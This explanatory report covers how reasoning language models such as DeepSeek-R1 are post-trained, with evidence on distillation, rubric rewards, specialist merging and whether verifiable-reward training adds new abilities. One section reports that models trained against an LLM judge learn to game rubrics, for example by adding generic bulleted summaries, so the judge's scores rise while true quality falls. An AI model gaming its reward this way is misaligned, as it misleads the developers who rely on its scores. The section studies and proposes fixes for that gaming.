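R1-Zero's post-training used no human demonstrations, but people supplied almost everything the training relied on, so it is misleading to say, as is sometimes done, that the model learned to reason without human data. The maths questions came from exams and competitions, from regional contests to international olympiads, and each had a reference answer. The bug-fixing tasks came from real reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, with tests to check the repairs. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning training needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute more than it needs large-scale human annotation.

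According to DeepSeek, the base model had also been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces, because its pretraining data included so much maths and code. DeepSeek says this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately. Some of R1-Zero's ability could therefore have come indirectly from other developers' post-training.

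To test whether the base model's training data had to include reasoning models' outputs, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So the method can work on a base model that wasn't trained on text from o1 or its successors. But Qwen2-Math-7B was still trained on many worked solutions by people, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score.

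The quality of the base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, these models tended to repeat themselves. Substantial gains appeared only when the team moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that specialized pretraining on maths can partly make up for a smaller size.

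### A similar result with demonstrations

Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in the same week as R1-Zero and reached nearly the same maths scores with supervised fine-tuning included in its training. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents reinforcement learning as a new way to keep improving models when good pretraining data is limited. The team first fine-tuned the model on ordinary supervised data and a small set of demonstrations with long reasoning, then trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For maths, a trained model compared each answer with the answer key. A version that wrote out its reasoning before judging was right in 98.5% of spot checks, compared with 84.4% for one that gave a score directly. Like DeepSeek, the team used no process rewards, value model or tree search (a method that explores many branching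 solutions). The model could handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its answers grew longer as accuracy improved, so the team added a penalty on length. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, against R1-Zero's 77.9% and 95.9%. The two started from different base models, so this doesn't show that demonstrations make no difference, but it makes it unlikely that leaving them out was the main reason for R1-Zero's success.

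## Did each stage replace the one before?

The later stages did not replace the earlier ones. R1, the model DeepSeek built for users, learned from demonstrations, from checks on whether its answers were correct, and from preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* calls both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning indispensable to it. The bigger change was that models now wrote most of the demonstrations and judged the pairs of answers used for the helpfulness reward, while people mainly edited and checked.

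### R1's four stages

DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model it had used for R1-Zero, and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand worked solutions, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by the model from stage 2.
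4. Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards: rules scored the reasoning problems, and reward models scored the general requests added near the end.

To make the cold-start data, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from R1-Zero and kept readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve the product, because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's thoughts. It acknowledges that this style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

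In stage 3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the new samples, instead of continuing from the stage 2 model. The gains from the first round of reinforcement learning therefore reached R1 only through text the stage 2 model had written.

In stage 4, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the answer.

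### What did each stage change?

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
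| Chinese olympiad 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

The stage 1 model had never been through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so the drop on AIME from 77.9% to 59.0% does not show that demonstrations damaged its reasoning. A fairer comparison is with R1-Zero at the start of its training, when it scored 15.6%. By that measure, a few thousand demonstrations produced about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps, but only because R1-Zero had already found the solutions.

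Reinforcement learning in stage 2 then raised the AIME score by 15 points. It barely changed the IFEval score and lowered the ArenaHard score, so rewards for correct answers did little to improve chat.

Stage 3 brought the largest gain in code editing, which DeepSeek attributes to the added software engineering samples. Stage 4 raised scores by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but by only 1.7 on AIME. The preference rewards in the last 400 steps are the most likely cause of the chat gains, since rewards for checked answers had improved chat very little in stage 2.

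Those gains may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4 Turbo graded both chat tests. DeepSeek also used ArenaHard's prompt format to have DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of answers for the helpfulness model, so R1 trained on a signal that closely resembled one of its tests. Human votes give some independent support. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with o1 and a Gemini model, in a ranking that adjusts for style features such as length and formatting.

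The full pipeline made R1 a much better assistant than R1-Zero, but it didn't improve every kind of reasoning. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on the science test GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%).

### Who wrote the demonstrations?

R1's samples in stage 3 were far longer and more numerous than the short answers that contractors had written for InstructGPT:

| Subject | Samples | Average length in tokens |
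|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

Together they come to about 4.3 billion tokens, more than any developer could reasonably pay people to write.

DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples using the same basic method as *STaR*, keeping only the stage 2 model's correct solutions. Where a rule couldn't compare an answer with the known one, DeepSeek-V3 compared them. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

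For the other 200,000 or so, DeepSeek reused some of the demonstrations it had collected for DeepSeek-V3, covering writing, factual questions and translation. It had DeepSeek-V3 write out reasoning before answering some requests, but not simple ones such as "hello", and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek relied on demonstrations here because it had no dependable reward for tasks such as writing.

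Creating the samples took 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for R1-Zero and R1 together. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, those 5,000 hours would cost $10,000, not counting the annotators' work.

The demonstration limit is less restrictive when a model writes the demonstrations and a program filters them. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of four, the filter discards the failed attempt, and the next model trains only on the successes. The stage 3 model scored 78.1% on AIME, higher than the 74.0% scored by the model that had written most of its reasoning samples, although the test has only 30 problems. New problems and reliable checks now matter more than the skill of the people writing answers.

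### Can smaller models learn reasoning by imitation?

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, a practice known as distillation. The models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning.

To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, or over five million attempts at problems. These are the results for two models from the same base, in percent:

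| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The small model scored higher on every test when it was trained to imitate R1's samples than when it was trained with reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can't reward a good solution until the small model produces one, whereas R1's samples provide good solutions from the start.

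The smallest distilled model scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score. It scored well below GPT-4o in science (33.8% against 49.9%) and coding (16.9% against 32.9%), so its AIME score is a poor guide to its general ability.

These results seem to contradict Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitating ChatGPT taught models its style but little of its ability. But DeepSeek used stronger base models and many more samples, and its samples included long reasoning with correct final answers. DeepSeek's experiment doesn't show which difference mattered most.

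Distillation gave supervised fine-tuning a major new use, but it requires a teacher model that has already been trained. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Can reasoning help when no program can check the answer?

A program can't check a meal plan or an essay outline against an answer key. A model might still write better ones if it reasons first, and developers could already score the results with a reward model trained on human preferences.

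*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) combined RLHF with the written reasoning used in training on verifiable rewards. Given a prompt x, the policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer y, and a preference reward model r scores only the answer. Training maximizes the average of r(x, y), as in RLHF, but the policy can use the reasoning to plan its answer.

They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 real user requests. For every model that reasoned first, they trained a counterpart with the same method and reward model that answered directly. These are the average scores on three chat tests for the models that began with supervised fine-tuning and then trained with GRPO:

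| Starting model | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning helped with chat in every pair, but on a test of general knowledge, the model built on the Qwen base scored 67.3 when it reasoned first and 72.8 when it answered directly.

Reasoning learned mainly from maths did not carry over well to chat and creative writing. On these tasks, Bhaskar and colleagues' models beat maths-trained reasoning models of similar size, including two distilled from R1, by 10 to 25 points on average. Rewards based on checked answers could not fully replace preference rewards for this kind of work.

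### Turning a judgement into a checklist

A preference score doesn't explain why one answer is better. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a language model judges whether each item is present. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward for reinforcement learning:

r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)] / [w₁ + … + wₖ]

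Each c is 1 if answer y meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. With a single criterion, such as whether the answer matches a key, this becomes the ordinary reward in RLVR.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding pitfalls 0.9. Suppose someone with sudden chest pain asks what to take, and the rubric has four items: tell the person to call an ambulance (essential), list other warning signs (important), use plain language (optional) and don't suggest taking someone else's prescription drugs (pitfall). An answer that calls for an ambulance and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two items, scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, and so does an answer that does everything except mention an ambulance.

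The team found fixed weights brittle and got its best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10.

In one experiment, it trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
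| Judge's rating with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The experts' answers helped much more as a source of rubric criteria than as text for the model to copy. Human knowledge still mattered, since rubrics written without a reference answer worked less well.

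Rubric training has an advantage on HealthBench, which also grades answers with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader, so a model that had learned what that judge rewarded would have scored well. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test that avoids most of this problem, rubric training brought a relative gain of up to 7% over unguided ratings, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

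Developers can use rubrics alongside exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions gave better results than using either alone.

### How models game a rubric

When a language model grades answers against a checklist, the reward is still a learned one. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, warned on 10 September 2026 that the scores from a judge used in training can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

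*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much, both graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then began to fall from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in reward models trained on preferences. In one DeepSeek run, the helpfulness reward similarly rose while the model got worse at competitive programming.

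A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could still have made more mistakes as the answers changed, but their other evidence suggests gaming. Many rubrics contained the same generic items, such as "well-organized", so a model could earn credit on thousands of prompts by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary.

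To fix this, the team leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so no single trick earns a reward every time. They score all 16 answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric to keep the comparison fair. If three criteria are nearly identical and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the whole group half the time.

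Dropping half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. The peaks were similar in both cases, so a developer who could regularly check the model with a better judge might do nearly as well by stopping training early.

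A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from cases in which the judge wrongly credits a criterion. When the rubric is incomplete, even strong judges using it favour answers that judges without it rate as worse overall.

Other evidence favours rubrics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace overoptimization to rewards that don't separate excellent answers from very good ones. They built rubrics to make that distinction, and these substantially reduced overoptimization. Careful rubrics can therefore make a learned reward more robust, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that developers still need an independent measure of quality during long training runs.

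### Training specialists and merging them

R1 learned maths, coding and general conversation in a single sequence of training stages. By 2026, several developers were training a separate specialist for each area and then combining them. Lambert and Timbers trace this approach to MiMo-V2-Flash, a January 2026 model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

Xiaomi started with supervised fine-tuning, then trained about six specialists with the older methods. In the last stage, a single student model learned from all of them through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the relevant specialist supplies the probability it would have given each token. Training reduces this quantity, a KL divergence:

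D = E[Σ log(π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

π is the student, π_T is the specialist teacher, and the average is over the student's own answers. Suppose the student working on the baker's problem writes that 6 times 12 is 62. If the student gives "62" a probability of 0.3 and the maths teacher gives it 0.001, that token adds log 300, or 5.7, to the sum. A token adds nothing if both models give it the same probability.

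The student therefore gets a signal at every token, as with demonstrations, while training on its own text, as in reinforcement learning. But D is smallest when the student matches its teachers, so this stage mainly combines existing skills. The specialists still have to learn those skills from demonstrations and rewards.

Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the change. Training one model on maths, coding and multi-step tasks at once eventually improves some skills while making others worse. Separate teams can work on specialists in parallel, which suits a large organization. Researchers had also become better at on-policy distillation.

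DeepSeek moved to this recipe gradually. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialists, used supervised fine-tuning to distil them into one model, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it used on-policy distillation with more than ten specialists. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, went through two rounds of on-policy distillation with more than ten teachers. Lambert lists OpenAI's latest GPT models among those using the method.

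Other developers kept closer to R1's approach. For MAI-Thinking-1, also from June 2026, Microsoft trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, combined them through supervised fine-tuning on their reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The Chinese model GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for tasks that involve many actions, then for general use.

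### How much computing goes to post-training?

SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures that Lambert reproduces, that post-training takes more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in late 2026. Pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, but if the companies' total computing grew tenfold over the same period, pretraining would use slightly more computing than before. SemiAnalysis also writes that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs.

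Anthropic's IPO filing is consistent with the estimate but can't confirm it, because it doesn't separate spending on pretraining from spending on post-training. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.93 billion of that (66%) went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

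Other evidence supports the direction of the change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI prioritized post-training because additional compute brought better returns there. In February 2026, a Scale AI manager said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

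Much of the computing goes into generating and grading attempts. Lambert cites figures for a million attempts from one day of a Microsoft training run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for maths and science, and 93 for software engineering, where the model went through 249 turns. Where no exact check exists, another language model often has to grade the result, which takes more computing.

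## Does reward for correct answers teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. It has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, because the chance of failing every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.6%. If RLVR, or training on checked answers, then raises its success rate per attempt to 60%, someone who asks only once is far more likely to get a correct answer. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts rises only from 99.4% to almost exactly 100%.

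This measure is usually called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the problems. Researchers who think RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities rely on pass@k with a large k. Their critics prefer to measure how reliable a model is, or whether its reasoning is sound.

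Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, doesn't cleanly separate what a model can do from what it can't. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 2.5%. If training raised that to 60%, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although the base model could already produce the answer. The dividing line falls at about one success in 370 attempts, where pass@256 is 50%, and it would move if the number of attempts changed.

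### Base models catch up when they get more tries

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR models with the models they started from. For maths, the starting models were Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Coding problems and maths problems with images gave similar results.

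The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others (all figures in percent):

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
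| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit on new problems and barely changed pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. This looks like overfitting to the 2,000 training problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting both measures, since they can move in opposite directions.

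In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7% after training, close to the base model's 69.1%. The evidence that this training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that it must narrow that range.

Results on individual problems are similar. On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

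A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the stronger R1, a method called distillation, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write.

Their own training run covered only about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and they leave open whether much more training would give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

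### Can a lucky guess count as an ability?

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer without solving the problem. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Their starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, answered every problem correctly at least once in 8,192 attempts. But random guessing among the 30 answers would have a 99.98% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would still have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

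Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing is also nearly impossible in coding, where a program has to pass every test. This evidence makes it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but the AIME sample is tiny.

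*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* reports a much larger check with a different outcome. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning had to be correct as well as the answer, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts.

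The advantage was less apparent on easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. The judge of the reasoning was also a model, an 8-billion-parameter one distilled from a version of R1. The researchers ran it several times on each solution and read some of its verdicts themselves, but it could still be biased toward the kind of written-out reasoning it had learned from, which would help the trained model.

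Dragoi and colleagues suggest measuring reliability instead. Their score, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five tasks where the test problems differed from the training problems, the share of problems that the model solved at least 80% of the time rose from 1.1% before GRPO to 12.0% after. The score is useful to anyone who has to depend on the model, but it doesn't show where the ability came from. With τ at 0.2, the model that went from 2% to 60% would count as having gained a problem, even though its base model could almost always solve it at least once in 256 tries.

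### Would longer training change the result?

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) offers another reply: earlier experiments stopped too soon. As the paper on correct reasoning summarizes the argument, previous studies may have trained on a single subject, such as maths, and for too few steps for real exploration to begin. Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also acknowledged some loss of range as measured by pass@k, so *ProRL* is only partly a rebuttal.

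*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) is a more direct challenge. It reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. The gains persisted on LiveCodeBench, which the paper took as a sign that base models may have been guessing on other tests. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with different models on an earlier version of that benchmark. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model, the training data and the amount of training.

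### How can random rewards help?

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, then even a poor reward might do some of the work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained heavily on maths. They changed what earned the reward and measured the gain on MATH-500, starting from 49.4%:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
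|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the starting model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

When a Qwen model was rewarded by coin toss, its score rose almost three quarters as much as when it was rewarded for correct answers. This and other substitutes for rewarding correct answers mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, often lowering their scores. They helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on that test, while the substitutes changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

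Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers using code to about 90% or more, even with spurious rewards. If the model got no better at reasoning in code, always using it would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. More frequent use of code would then explain at most about half of the coin-toss gain.

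In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues say random rewards strengthen existing habits because of clipping in GRPO, which limits how far each update can raise a token's probability. Random rewards favour good and bad answers equally over many attempts, so their effects should otherwise cancel out. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.8 to 0.96, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, so clipping leaves more room to strengthen what the model already tends to do.

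Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated the size of this bias and found it too small to provide a useful learning signal. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. Tossing a coin for each of 16 answers rewards one wrong answer on average when 14 are right, but six when only 4 are right.

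### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. It completed none of the problems from a newer benchmark.

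The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen on these problems, rewarding answers at random made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base model scored much worse with a chat template in the prompt than without one. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template. A comparison that starts from the lower score therefore counts learning the format as part of the gain from RLVR.

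Contamination is a strong reason not to judge Qwen by MATH-500, but it can't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues found such gains on synthetic problems too in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released many checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Random rewards did little for checkpoints from pretraining, but began to produce large gains in some runs with checkpoints from mid-training, a later stage of next-token prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text.

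In one experiment, the team trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after mid-training began, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint generated the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 4.5. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both checkpoints learned from the same accidentally rewarded mistakes.

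The best run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, a much larger gain than the average. But a developer would need an answer key to know which of the 16 runs to keep. The experiment shows that the ability was within the model's reach, but not that random rewards are a reliable way to bring it out.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model improved with 100 maths prompts, as Shao's team had found, but with 10,000 varied prompts it barely improved on MATH and got worse on another maths test. OLMo 3 didn't benefit even from the 100 maths prompts. It scored 86% on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning, but about 32% after training with random rewards on those prompts.

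*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Several causes probably contribute. Even so, if a new training method has improved only Qwen on old maths benchmarks, its reward may account for little of the improvement.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorize?

We can also judge a training method by how well the skills it teaches carry over to changed tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a navigation task and a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In the card game, the model trained with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, and was then tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning improved its play under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning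 made it worse. The researchers still used some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that the model would answer in a usable format.

Two tasks are too little evidence for a claim as broad as the title's. What FLAN learned from varied demonstrations carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task, whereas demonstrations of one game with one set of rules give a model little evidence that rules can change. DeepSeek's small models also learned more from R1's written solutions than from reinforcement learning applied to them directly. How far supervised fine-tuning generalizes depends heavily on the variety and content of the demonstrations.

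Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can also use the model's mistakes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied learning from correct answers and learning from wrong ones separately. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its correct answers more probable, which closely resembles supervised fine-tuning on its own successes. They trained another copy only to make its wrong answers less probable.

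The copy that learned from successes improved on single attempts (pass@1) but did worse than the base model when each had more than eight attempts. The copy that learned only from mistakes did about as well on single attempts as models trained with PPO and GRPO, and it matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts.

Suppose a model gives a wrong next step a probability of 0.5, and two different correct steps 0.3 and 0.2. Rewarding the more likely correct step takes probability from the other correct step as well as from the mistake, whereas penalizing the mistake raises the probability of both correct steps. Training on checked answers therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of solutions a model produces, and developers can reduce the narrowing by giving more weight to penalties for mistakes. Zhu and colleagues describe penalizing mistakes as refining what the model already knows. The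 penalty shifts probability towards alternatives that the model already rated as fairly likely, so it can't help much if they are all wrong.

### What controlled experiments add

Nobody knows exactly what ordinary models learned from their pretraining text. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own small models (100 million parameters) entirely on synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

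On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, worked less well. Researchers who disagree about whether RLVR adds new abilities may therefore have been testing different levels of difficulty.

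The models also needed enough exposure to a problem's setting during pretraining. The team wrote problems with the same underlying arithmetic but a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining data included only the simplest problems in that setting.

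Mid-training on problems near the limit of the model's ability also helped. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Some of RLVR's apparent success in a commercial model may therefore depend on the mid-training that preceded it.

These models are tiny and can do only arithmetic, so the thresholds may not apply to large models. But the results fit the fact that GRPO learns only from problems the model sometimes solves.

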